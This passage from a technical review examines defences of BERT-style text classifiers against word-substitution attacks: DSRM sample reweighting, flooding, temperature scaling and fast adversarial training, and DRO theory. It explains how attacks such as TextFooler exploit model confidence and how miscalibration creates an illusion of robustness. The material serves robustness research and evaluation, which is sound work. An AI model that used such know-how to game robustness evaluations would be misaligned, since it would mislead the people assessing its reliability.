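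4. Calculate the gradient of that held-out loss with respect to the weights of the training sentences.
5. Add η times this gradient to the weights, where η is a step size.
6. Update the real model on the same training sentences, using the new weights.

The fourth step has to differentiate through the virtual update, because the training weights affect the held-out loss only through the copy's parameters. Gao and colleagues use a software library called Higher for this. They describe the virtual update as starting from the model's current parameters, but the printed pseudocode copies the model only once, at the beginning. Taken literally, the pseudocode would put the copy through a separate run of ordinary training. The calculation below assumes a fresh copy at every step.

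The meaning of ε changes again in the experiments, from the theory's limit on the length of a perturbation to a fixed threshold for the mean loss. Gao and colleagues use gradient ascent on the weights to raise the mean loss to this threshold, and truncate the weights if the loss goes higher. They report that values of 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5 work well.

### Which sentences gain weight

The chain rule shows what the algorithm does to each sentence. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training sample i with respect to the model's parameters. Let h be the gradient of the held-out loss, measured after the virtual update. If that update uses plain gradient descent with learning rate α, it gives

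$$
\theta^*=\theta-\alpha\sum_i w_i g_i
$$

A small increase in the weight wᵢ moves θ* in the direction −gᵢ. The gradient of the held-out loss with respect to wᵢ, and the new weight, are therefore

$$
\frac{\partial L_{\text{held-out}}}{\partial w_i}=-\alpha\,g_i\cdot h,\qquad w_i=1-\eta\alpha\,g_i\cdot h
$$

The product gᵢ·h is positive when learning from sample i also reduces the held-out loss, and the sample then loses weight. A sample gains weight when its gradient opposes the held-out gradient, so learning from it increases the loss on the held-out sentences.

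Weighting by loss can rank sentences in the opposite order. Suppose h = (1, 0) and ηα = 0.2. A sentence with a loss of 2.0 and a gradient of (2, 1) gets a weight of 0.6, and one with a loss of 0.4 and a gradient of (−1, 0.5) gets a weight of 1.2. Each of the three rules in the table above would give more weight to the first sentence because its loss is higher.

The same can happen with real text. If a model has not learned that "tedious" usually signals a negative review, reviews containing the word may have high losses in both the training and held-out batches. Their gradients point the same way, so DSRM reduces the weight of the training reviews that would teach the model this association. If one of those reviews is mislabelled as positive, its gradient points the other way, so DSRM increases its weight.

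The algorithm thus looks for the training weights that would most harm held-out performance after one step, then trains with them. This is a kind of worst case over the distribution the model learns from, whereas the DSRM objective takes the worst case over the distribution on which the loss is measured.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, used the same virtual update and held-out gradient with the opposite sign. To cope with mislabelled and unbalanced training data, they gave more weight to samples whose gradients agreed with those of a small, clean held-out set. They also set negative weights to zero and scaled the rest to sum to 1, two steps that the DSRM pseudocode omits.

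In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) analysed reweighting with the usual sign for very wide networks with a squared loss. They assumed that the gradients of the network's output are similar for samples in the same class and opposed for samples in different classes. Early in training, the weights of correctly labelled samples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled samples fall to 0. Once the loss on the clean held-out set is small, the signal becomes too weak to keep mislabelled samples out. The same calculation with DSRM's reversed sign suggests that it would initially favour mislabelled samples, but the weights would not become as extreme because DSRM resets them to 1 for every batch.

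These formulas are exact only for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which is commonly used to fine-tune BERT, rescale the step for each parameter, so the sign of gᵢ·h only roughly indicates which samples gain weight.

### What the weights could regularise

Regularisation is any change to training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Putting DSRM's weights into the real update shows how they might have this effect. Compared with an ordinary step, the reweighted step moves the parameters by an extra

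$$
\eta\alpha^2\sum_i (g_i\cdot h)\,g_i
$$

To first order, this extra movement raises the held-out loss by ηα²Σ(gᵢ·h)², which is never negative. The weights slow learning that would help both the training and held-out sentences, and give more influence to training sentences that conflict with the held-out ones. This could keep the model from becoming overconfident on typical sentences, but it could also reduce clean accuracy.

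*Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method from some of the same research group at Fudan University, more directly keeps the training loss from getting too low. It builds on flooding, which sets a minimum level b for the loss and replaces the loss J with |J − b| + b. Training takes ordinary steps while J is above b and reverses direction when J falls below b.

A step down followed by a step up almost cancels out. A Taylor expansion shows that the small movement left over is

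$$
-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla_\theta\lVert g\rVert^2
$$

where g is the gradient of the training loss. The model therefore drifts towards parameters where this gradient is small, and Liu and colleagues argue that the smoother loss there makes it more robust. The calculation concerns changes to the parameters, however, whereas an attacker changes the input.

Liu and colleagues choose b by comparing the gradients of different training batches. If the gradients point in opposing directions on average, learning from one batch makes the model worse on others, which they treat as a sign of overfitting. They set b to the training loss just before this happens. DSRM uses the same kind of comparison to weight individual sentences, but it does not reverse whole training steps, so the flooding calculation does not apply to it.

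Gao and colleagues report no experiments with the sign reversed, with random weights or with weights based directly on the loss. Their results therefore cannot show whether robustness depends on which sentences gain weight or whether any similar disturbance to training would have worked.

### Accuracy under attack

Gao and colleagues tested DSRM on BERT-base, a version of BERT with 110 million parameters. They trained each model for eight passes through the data with three random seeds, and reported averages. The four tasks were:

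- SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- IMDB, which asks the same about whole reviews, averaging 268 words.
- AG News, which sorts news items into four topics.
- QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

They ran three attacks, TextFooler, BERTAttack and TextBugger, on the whole SST-2 test set and on 1,000 samples from each of the other datasets. BERTAttack uses BERT to suggest replacement words, and TextBugger chooses among several kinds of change to important words.

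The comparison included PGD and FreeLB, which both perturb word embeddings, and FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB with more search steps. It also included Flooding-X and InfoBERT, which adds penalties meant to make the model rely on stable features. Accuracy under TextFooler was:

| Training method | SST-2 | QNLI | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.7% | 5.8% | 10.3% | 28.6% |
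| PGD | 8.3% | 14.3% | 26.0% | 36.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 14.3% | 16.4% | 45.3% | 51.5% |
| InfoBERT | 12.5% | 18.0% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Flooding-X | 28.4% | 25.6% | 45.5% | 42.4% |
| DSRM | 32.8% | 27.6% | 56.3% | 62.9% |

DSRM had the highest accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. Its lead was largest on AG News, where it kept 58.6% accuracy under BERTAttack, compared with 41.8% for FreeLB++, the next best method. The exception was BERTAttack on QNLI, where DSRM reached 20.4%, FreeLB++ 20.7% and FreeLB 21.4%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to DSRM's lower clean accuracy and suggest that it misclassified a few sentences that are hard to attack. The gap of one percentage point between DSRM and FreeLB is also within the sampling error for 1,000 sentences.

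With DSRM instead of ordinary fine-tuning, clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.5% on SST-2, from 90.6% to 90.1% on QNLI and from 93.9% to 93.5% on AG News, but rose from 92.1% to 93.4% on IMDB.

Flooding-X came closest to DSRM on SST-2, and it doesn't use adversarial examples either. Liu and colleagues had already concluded in 2022 that adversarial examples "are not a must" for improving robustness. The success of both methods suggests that some forms of regularisation make text classifiers harder to attack, whether or not they involve a worst-case distribution.

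The size of DSRM's lead is less certain, because the results for the other methods vary between papers. Both groups tested several of the same methods against TextFooler:

| Dataset and method | Flooding-X paper (2022) | DSRM paper (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 10.8% | 5.7% |
| SST-2, PGD | 16.6% | 8.3% |
| SST-2, Flooding-X | 34.9% | 28.4% |
| QNLI, PGD | 28.1% | 14.3% |
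| AG News, PGD | 37.2% | 36.8% |
| AG News, Flooding-X | 42.4% | 42.4% |

On SST-2, the 2022 result for Flooding-X is higher than DSRM's 32.8%, and on QNLI, the 2022 result for PGD is slightly higher than DSRM's 27.6%. However, Liu and colleagues trained for ten passes and tested the final models, while Gao and colleagues trained for eight and averaged over the best three saved versions. These differences make DSRM's small leads on SST-2 and QNLI unreliable, but its results on IMDB and AG News are well above every competing result in either paper.

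The results of adversarial training also depend heavily on its settings. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of search steps for FreeLB on IMDB, accuracy peaked at about 30 steps against TextFooler, 20 against TextBugger and 40 against BERTAttack. These peaks were 4 to 10 percentage points higher than the results when they fixed the number of steps at ten and varied the perturbation size. Comparing DSRM with adversarial training that uses too few steps would therefore make DSRM look better than it is.

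### Changing the threshold

Gao and colleagues also varied ε between 0 and 2. Up to about 0.2, both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack improved. At higher values, the models became much harder to attack but lost clean accuracy. They recommend thresholds from 0.8 to 1.5, all in this higher range.

They report that the trade-off starts earlier with DSRM than with other adversarial training methods. They attribute this to DSRM changing how much the original samples count, whereas a model trained on perturbed inputs can still fit those samples. Another possible reason, based on the weight formula, is that DSRM holds back learning that would improve performance on held-out data.

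### A test by another group

Formento and colleagues included DSRM in their own comparison on MR, a set of film-review sentences with about 8,500 training samples. They used BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model with a different pre-training procedure. Their fourth attack, PWWS, takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. The table gives accuracy under attack, with ordinary training before the arrow and DSRM after it:

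| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 13.8% → 20.0% | 12.0% → 25.2% |
| BERTAttack | 32.6% → 32.6% | 33.2% → 39.8% |
| TextBugger | 5.8% → 11.0% | 5.0% → 9.8% |
| PWWS | 21.2% → 25.6% | 24.0% → 29.0% |

DSRM helped in seven of the eight comparisons, and BERT's clean accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.6%. The gains were smaller than most in the original paper. Each result comes from one run on 500 test sentences, so the improvement for BERT under TextFooler amounts to 31 sentences.

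The published threshold did not improve accuracy under attack in these experiments, so Formento and colleagues set it to 0.5 for MR, and to 50 for SST-2 and AG News, which in practice removed the limit. On MR they also trained DSRM for 50 passes and kept the best model.

It is unclear how closely their version matches the original algorithm. They say they followed the publication except for the threshold, but they list DSRM among methods that perturb embeddings and describe it as acting when the loss falls below a threshold. Gao and colleagues change sample weights and do not perturb the embeddings.

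The best-performing method in this comparison used adversarial examples. Formento and colleagues used TextFooler to generate altered sentences for a tenth of the training data, then trained BERT to represent clean and altered sentences similarly. This raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attack to 39.0%, almost twice DSRM's. Simply adding TextFooler's sentences to the training data lowered accuracy from 13.8% to 11.8%, so the benefit of adversarial examples depended on the training method.

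### Training time

DSRM needs no search for perturbed inputs, but its virtual update and held-out gradient take time. Gao and colleagues measured the seconds needed for one pass through the training data:

| Training method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 227 | 371 | 816 |
| DSRM | 607 | 1,013 | 2,744 |
| TAVAT | 829 | 1,439 | 2,811 |
| FreeLB | 911 | 1,558 | 3,151 |
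| PGD | 1,142 | 1,980 | 4,236 |
| FreeLB++ | 2,278 | 3,802 | 5,348 |

TAVAT is a form of adversarial training that limits the perturbation of each token (a word or part of a word). DSRM took roughly half as long as PGD on SST-2 and IMDB, but only 2% less time than TAVAT on AG News. DSRM took 2.7 to 3.4 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, in line with the factor of three that Ren and colleagues estimated for their similar algorithm. Flooding adds much less time. Liu and colleagues, using different hardware, measured 272 seconds on SST-2 with flooding and 260 without it.

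### The proposed explanation and its limits

Gao and colleagues attribute DSRM's robustness to a smoother loss. They plotted training and test losses on SST-2 and IMDB after each pass through the data. Ordinary fine-tuning began to overfit after one pass, while DSRM kept the two losses closer together and its test losses varied less between samples. They say this happens because DSRM gives more weight to samples with high losses.

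The plots support the claim that DSRM reduces overfitting, but they do not show how the loss changes when someone alters an input, which is what matters for an attack. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly for Flooding-X by adding random noise to the input embeddings. The loss changed less than with the other training methods they compared, but random noise is a much weaker test than a search for the worst perturbation. The explanation based on high losses fits the closed-form weights better than it fits the algorithm, which can reduce the weight of a sentence with a high loss.

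Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only common benchmarks, and suggest trying other tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. They call for more accurate and efficient estimates of the adversarial loss. They also leave open whether DSRM suffers from robust overfitting, in which a model becomes less resistant to attacks on new data as training continues.

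## Whether accuracy under attack shows real robustness in text classifiers

Gao and colleagues measured DSRM's robustness with TextFooler, BERTAttack and TextBugger, using the default settings of TextAttack, a library of text attacks. These attacks use the model's confidence to choose which words to change. If a training method distorts that confidence, an attack can miss sentences that would fool the model. Accuracy under attack then rises even though the model is no more robust. This is a form of gradient masking, although the attacks compute no gradients.

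### How confidence guides the search

TextFooler relies on small differences in probability at every stage. It uses them to rank the words by the effect of deleting each one. When no synonym for a word changes the label, it uses them to pick the most damaging synonym before moving to the next word.

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

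$$
P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{\,l_j/T}}
$$

Here l_c is the logit of class c, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A low temperature makes the model more confident in its top class, and a high one brings the probabilities closer together. The temperature doesn't change which class has the highest probability, so the predictions stay the same.

Suppose the "positive" logit for a review is 4 higher than the "negative" one. Deleting "superb" cuts the lead to 2, and deleting "film" cuts it to 3.5. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "positive" falls from 98.2% to 88.1% without "superb" and to 97.1% without "film", so the attack starts with "superb". At a temperature of 0.1, all three probabilities are within about two billionths of 1, and the usual 32-bit number format rounds them to exactly 1, so the attack can't use them to rank the words. Yet any rewording that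 puts the "negative" logit ahead still changes the label.

### Raising confidence without changing a prediction

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa. They attacked the models with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE (which uses BERT to suggest replacement words) and DeepWordBug (which alters individual characters). Their main results are averages over three training runs of DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, the set of film-review sentences that other papers call MR.

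First they took ordinarily trained models and lowered the temperature. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although not one prediction had changed.

They then recalibrated the models, using a labelled validation set to find the temperature at which each model's probabilities best fit the true labels. The attacker ran the search on the recalibrated copy and gave the resulting sentences to the original model. Both misclassify the same sentences because they predict the same labels. Accuracy under attack returned to 17.8%.

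Some training methods cause the same problem by accident. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training designed for images, computes a better direction for updating the model when an input has several worst perturbations. Raina and colleagues adapted it to text and traced the trained models' extreme confidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales every gradient to the same length before the update. Gradients normally shrink as the training loss approaches zero, so rescaling them probably keeps pushing the logits apart after the model has fitted the data.

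| Training method | Average confidence, clean sentences | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, temperature lowered afterwards | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

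Without gradient normalisation, PGD and FreeLB kept their accuracy after recalibration, but they had gained only about two percentage points over ordinary training. DDi-AT became more robust when it used seven steps instead of three to search for perturbations. Its recalibrated accuracy under PWWS rose from 23.1% to 31.2%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary training.

Raina and colleagues also checked that high confidence disrupts the search. They compared TextFooler's ranking of the words in each sentence before and after lowering the temperature, and the average rank correlation was only 0.29. With two classes and exact arithmetic, temperature cannot change this ranking, because a larger lead for one class's score over the other's always gives that class a higher probability. Rounding is therefore a likely cause of the low correlation.

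Very low confidence can hide adversarial examples too. On Rotten Tomatoes, raising the temperature until the average confidence was 50.00007% had little effect on accuracy under TextFooler, but it raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 32.2%. Ordinary recalibration removed almost none of this gain. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack succeeds most often was slower, but it reduced accuracy to 22.0%.

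### A higher training temperature

The same paper gives evidence that models can become more robust without adversarial examples. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by a high temperature during training and set it back to 1 afterwards. At a training temperature of 200, a gap of 4 between two logits shrinks to 0.02, so reducing the loss requires much larger gaps.

The resulting models were extremely overconfident, which inflated their accuracy under TextFooler. It fell from 56.6% to 26.8% after recalibration, still well above the 18.8% of models trained at a temperature of 1. Accuracy under the other three attacks also remained 3 to 14 percentage points higher, while clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

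Raina and colleagues suggest that wider gaps between the logits make the label harder to change. But if training had only widened the gaps by the same factor for every sentence, recalibration would have undone the effect, so training must also have changed how the model responds to different words. They leave a full explanation to future work.

On this dataset, adding adversarial perturbations to high-temperature training made little difference to accuracy under TextFooler. After recalibration, accuracy was 24.6% with PGD, 25.2% with FreeLB and 26.9% with extra training sentences from DeepWordBug, compared with 26.8% for clean data alone. All of these models still misclassified most sentences under attack.

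The benefit varied with the dataset. The table gives recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler at a training temperature of 1 and at the temperature that gave the best result, which favours the method because the choice uses the test results:

| Task | Temperature 1 | Best higher temperature | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 5.4% | 9.2% | 83.7% → 84.2% |
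| QNLI | 20.7% | 23.5% | 93.2% → 93.0% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 38.8% | 43.9% | 87.5% → 88.2% |
| Twitter posts, six emotions | 6.5% | 11.8% | 92.7% → 85.7% |

The gains on QNLI and MRPC are no larger than the variation between training runs, and the gain on Twitter posts came with a large loss of clean accuracy. On AG News, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. When Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 of the AG News training samples, the same temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 32.3% to 38.3%. They do not know why the effect is reversed on the full dataset.

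### A wider comparison of defences

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared defences on six datasets and four pre-trained models, attacking the full test sets where most earlier papers had used samples. Three of the methods, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, perturb word embeddings. The others work on clean inputs. They include Flooding-X, training at a temperature of 10, and label smoothing, which tells the model to aim for a probability below 100% on the correct label. These are BERT's accuracies under TextFooler:

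| Training method | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| TAVAT | 10.7% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 52.2% |
| Flooding-X | 11.6% | 5.4% | 7.5% | 49.6% |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
| Training temperature of 10 | 41.6% | 35.3% | 41.6% | 52.0% |

Label smoothing beat all three embedding methods on the film reviews, although its lead over PGD on MR was only eight sentences. The embedding methods did better on MRPC, but they were much slower to train. With RoBERTa, PGD took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training on SST-2 and 10.2 times as long on MRPC, while the clean-input methods took at most 1.3 times as long.

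Much of the gain that appears to put high-temperature training far ahead is probably an illusion. On MR with DeBERTa, Wang and Lin report that a training temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%, but they do not mention recalibrating the models before attacking them. At the same temperature on the same dataset, Raina and colleagues found a recalibrated accuracy of 23.2%, against 18.8% at a temperature of 1, although training details differ between the papers. Wang and Lin credit the method with countering the illusion of robustness, but Raina and colleagues found that it produces one unless the evaluator recalibrates.

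The advantage almost disappeared on two multiple-choice tests of common sense. On SIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 58.0% with ordinary training, 59.2% with high-temperature training and 62.3% with TAVAT.

### The shrinking lead of Flooding-X

Flooding-X was DSRM's closest competitor on SST-2, and its results there now come from three groups. All three used BERT and TextFooler:

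| Source | Ordinary training | Flooding-X | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2022) | 10.8% | 34.9% | 24.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues (2023) | 5.7% | 28.4% | 22.7 points |
| Wang and Lin (2025) | 6.6% | 11.6% | 5.0 points |

Wang and Lin found that Flooding-X did slightly worse than ordinary training on SST-2 with RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They argue that keeping the loss above a fixed level stops the model from learning detailed decision boundaries. They also report that Zhu and Rao (2023) found flooding ineffective in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*.

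The set-ups may explain some of the difference. Wang and Lin trained for four passes on 6,920 sentences, while Gao and colleagues trained for eight passes on about 67,000 samples. Flooding does nothing until the training loss falls to a set minimum, so a short run on a small dataset leaves it less time to work. The smaller gain shows that a large gain from one of these methods may not carry over to a new set-up, but it isn't evidence that the earlier gains were illusory, since none of the three groups reports recalibrating.

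### Cheap perturbations can beat clean-data methods

Perturbing inputs may still work for text, despite the poor results of PGD and FreeLB. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) found that one large step and several small ones move BERT's word embeddings in similar directions, with the same sign in over 90% of dimensions. Perturbations of the same text were also similar from one pass through the data to the next. Their method therefore perturbs each text in a single step, starting from a random point in the direction of its previous perturbation.

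This needs two backward passes through the network for each training text, compared with six for five-step PGD. Yang and colleagues could therefore train for 30 passes through the data in the time that PGD takes for ten. They tested BERT on 800 samples from each dataset and took the results for the other methods from the Flooding-X paper:

| Method, accuracy under TextFooler | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
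|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| Flooding-X | 40.5% | 42.4% | 27.9% |
| Fast adversarial training | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the low-compute single step and the longer training. Starting from random perturbations instead of the previous ones lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

Fast adversarial training also beats DSRM's published results on IMDB and QNLI under TextFooler, BERTAttack and TextBugger. On AG News, the two score about the same under TextFooler, but DSRM is well ahead under BERTAttack (58.6% to 48.0%) and TextBugger (69.4% to 63.6%). The comparison is rough because ordinary fine-tuning on IMDB scored 24.5% in one paper and 10.3% in the other.

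Yang and colleagues also ran GBDA, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for replacement words. Under this attack, fast adversarial training had higher accuracy than Flooding-X on IMDB (46.8% against 40.0%) and AG News (26.5% against 16.3%), but lower accuracy on QNLI (42.3% against 47.8%). Yang and colleagues report no recalibration, and 30 passes over the data could make a model very confident, so these gains need the same check as those of the clean-data methods.

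### What this means for DSRM

Raina and colleagues did not test DSRM, so their results neither confirm nor refute its gains. They do show that TextFooler, one of the three attacks Gao and colleagues used, cannot distinguish a robust model from one with distorted confidence when run with default settings. They did not test BERTAttack or TextBugger, which also rely on the model's confidence and may have the same weakness.

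Distorting a model's confidence can greatly raise its accuracy under attack on AG News, the dataset where DSRM had its largest lead. Raina and colleagues raised DeBERTa's accuracy there from 31.6% to 84.8% by lowering the temperature, and to 59.2% by raising it. The first gain is larger than DSRM's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and the second is not far below.

DSRM holds back learning on typical sentences, so it seems more likely to lower the model's confidence than to raise it. Gao and colleagues do not report how confident their models were, so we don't know whether DSRM lowers confidence enough to disrupt an attack. They report that attacks needed more queries against DSRM and treat this as a sign of robustness, but an attack would also use more queries if the model's confidence scores no longer guided its search.

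Independent evidence is scarce. Formento and colleagues found smaller gains for DSRM on MR, using attacks that also depend on the model's confidence. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) cites DSRM, but Wang and Lin's benchmark does not include it.

Three checks on the trained models would go a long way towards settling the question:

- **Recalibration.** An evaluator would attack recalibrated copies of the DSRM model and an ordinary one, then test the resulting sentences on the originals. Since DSRM may lower confidence, the evaluator should also search for the temperature at which the attacks succeed most often. If DSRM keeps most of its lead, distorted confidence is not the explanation.
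- **Several attacks at their worst.** A sentence should count as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every attack. Gao and colleagues report each attack separately. Their AG News results would fit a combined accuracy of anything from about 4%, if each attack fools the model on different sentences, to 58.6%, if the strongest attack covers all the successes of the others.
- **Transferred examples.** Sentences that fool an ordinary BERT model should usually be less effective against DSRM than sentences found by attacking DSRM directly. If they are more effective, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples. This happened with DDi-AT, whose accuracy was 56.5% under a direct TextFooler attack and 52.5% on sentences transferred from an ordinary model. Transfer alone would still have badly overstated its robustness, since recalibration brought the figure down to 18.4%.

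## Whether some training set makes ordinary training robust

Besides changing the weights on training examples, a designer could change the training distribution by editing the inputs once. Anyone could then train an ordinary network on the edited data. If this worked, later users would get a robust model without running any attacks.

Changing the training set does make ordinary training robust in some simple problems. One such problem has two training points, with labels +1 and −1. In each, the first feature equals the label and 100 further features each equal a tenth of it. The model predicts θ·x and is trained by gradient descent from zero to minimise the squared error. An attacker may change every feature by up to 0.2. Ordinary training on these points gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.5 and each of the others 0.05. The coefficients add up to 5.5, so the attacker can shift a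 prediction by 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1, which is enough to turn 1 into −0.1 and flip the predicted label.

If we set the 100 weak features to zero in the training data, ordinary training gives the first feature a coefficient of 1 and the rest coefficients of 0. On the original inputs, the attacker can then only lower the prediction from 1 to 0.8. Reweighting the two original points would not have helped, because every weighting leads to the same coefficients.

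The edit was easy because we knew which features were fragile. Nobody has a list of fragile features for photographs or text, so in practice we need to know whether a suitable training set exists and how hard it is to find.

### Three theorems about mixtures

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, studied how DRO relates to ordinary training on a well-chosen dataset. They work with a slightly more general DRO problem:

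$$
\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \big(R_Q(\theta)-r_Q\big),\qquad R_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]
$$

The calibration constant r_Q is an allowance for distribution Q. A designer might give blurred photographs a larger allowance than sharp ones, so that the blurred ones do not dominate the worst case. Setting every constant to zero gives ordinary DRO.

Their first theorem covers a finite ambiguity set. Suppose θ* is a local minimum of the DRO problem and the expected loss under each distribution is differentiable there. Then θ* is a stationary point of the expected loss on some mixture of the distributions, so its gradient is zero at θ*. A mixture draws a fixed share of its samples from each distribution.

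The proof uses the gradient of each expected loss at θ*. If some weighted average of these gradients is zero, its weights define the mixture. Otherwise, a plane separates all the gradients from zero. A small step away from the gradients' side of the plane then lowers every loss, including the worst one, which contradicts the assumption that θ* is a local minimum.

Representing adversarial perturbations requires an infinite set of distributions, one for every rule that moves each input to a permitted neighbour. With an infinite set, weighted averages of the gradients can approach zero without reaching it, while the corresponding mixtures keep spreading out and never converge to a distribution. The second theorem rules this out by assuming tightness, which means that for any share of probability, however small, a single bounded region contains all but that share of every distribution in the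 set. Images satisfy this condition because pixel values have a limited range.

The second theorem also requires the gradient to be bounded, to vary continuously with the input and to change at a limited rate as the parameters change. It does not directly cover ReLU networks, because their gradients jump at the kinks. The conclusion is the same as before, except that the special distribution may be a limit of mixtures.

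Conversely, the third theorem shows that if θ* is a local minimum of the expected loss on some mixture, it is also a local minimum of the calibrated DRO problem with r_Q = R_Q(θ*). These constants make every calibrated loss zero at θ*, so a nearby model could do better only by lowering the loss on every distribution. That would also lower the loss on the mixture, which no nearby model can do.

### Why the theorems fall short of an equivalence

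The third theorem applies even to models with no robustness. Leaving every input unchanged is a permitted perturbation, so the clean data belong to the ambiguity set, and an ordinary model is a local minimum of the loss on them. If an attack raises this model's loss from 0.1 to 8, the theorem's allowance for the attacked distribution is 8. The model solves the calibrated problem only because the constants include its high loss under attack.

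The first two theorems promise a stationary point, which ordinary training may never reach. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with two loss curves, written here with a small quadratic term:

$$
C_1(\theta)=\tanh(1+\theta)+0.01\,\theta^2,\qquad C_2(\theta)=\tanh(1-\theta)+0.01\,\theta^2
$$

| θ | C₁ | C₂ | Worse of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
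| 2 | 1.04 | −0.72 | 1.04 | 0.16 |

The DRO solution is θ = 0. The slopes of the two losses cancel there, but both curves bend downwards, so θ = 0 is a local maximum of the average loss and training on the equal mixture moves away from it. Other mixtures do not help, because the slopes cancel only with equal weights. Common DRO algorithms, which alternate between adjusting the mixture and training on it, fail here for the same reason.

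Słowik and Bottou doubt that this happens often in large networks. Earlier measurements found that the loss surface along training paths is almost flat in most directions and curves strongly upwards in a few. Słowik and Bottou call it a "safe bet" that having many parameters often fixes the problem, but they do not prove it.

Convex losses rule out such maxima, but training on the mixture may still not minimise the worst-case loss. If the two losses are 1 + θ and 1 − θ, the worst case is lowest at θ = 0, but their average is 1 everywhere, so training on the mixture could stop at any value of θ.

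A more practical obstacle is that the proofs derive the distribution from the robust model θ*. If each input has only one worst perturbation for θ*, then by Danskin's theorem the parameter gradient of the highest loss near an input equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The special distribution is then the training data with the worst perturbation for θ* applied to every input. Reweighting clean samples cannot produce this distribution, because reweighting adds no new inputs. Constructing it this way requires both the robust model and the inner maximisation that the dataset was meant to replace.

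The distribution also depends on which perturbations the designer allows. If the pixel limit is very small, the model may still fail on larger changes that people cannot see. A larger limit may include changes that would confuse a person, and these can dominate the worst case unless the designer chooses suitable calibration constants. Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO moves the difficulty into these choices, and that using it against adversarial examples without a reliable measure of visual similarity may be fundamentally flawed.

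### A training set extracted from a robust network

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a "robust" version of CIFAR-10. Their theory is that networks rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change, like the 100 weak features in the linear example. They call these patterns non-robust features. To remove them, they used a network that had already learned to ignore them:

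1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with a budget of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the perturbation.
2. Pass a training image through this network and record the activations in the last layer before the output.
3. Pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, so that its activations come close to the recorded ones.
4. Give the adjusted image the label of the image in step 2.

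Because the pixel adjustments start from a random image, patterns that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in that image and so no longer predict the new label. This assumes that the adjustments don't change those patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly.

They then trained new networks in the ordinary way and tested them on the original, unmodified test images:

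| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.25 | PGD, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary, control dataset from a non-robust network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The control dataset came from the same procedure, but with an ordinary network in step 1. Training on it gave almost no robustness, so the gain came from the adversarially trained network and not from the image editing. Networks with other architectures also became more robust when trained on the robust dataset, so the images probably do not merely encode the first network's parameters.

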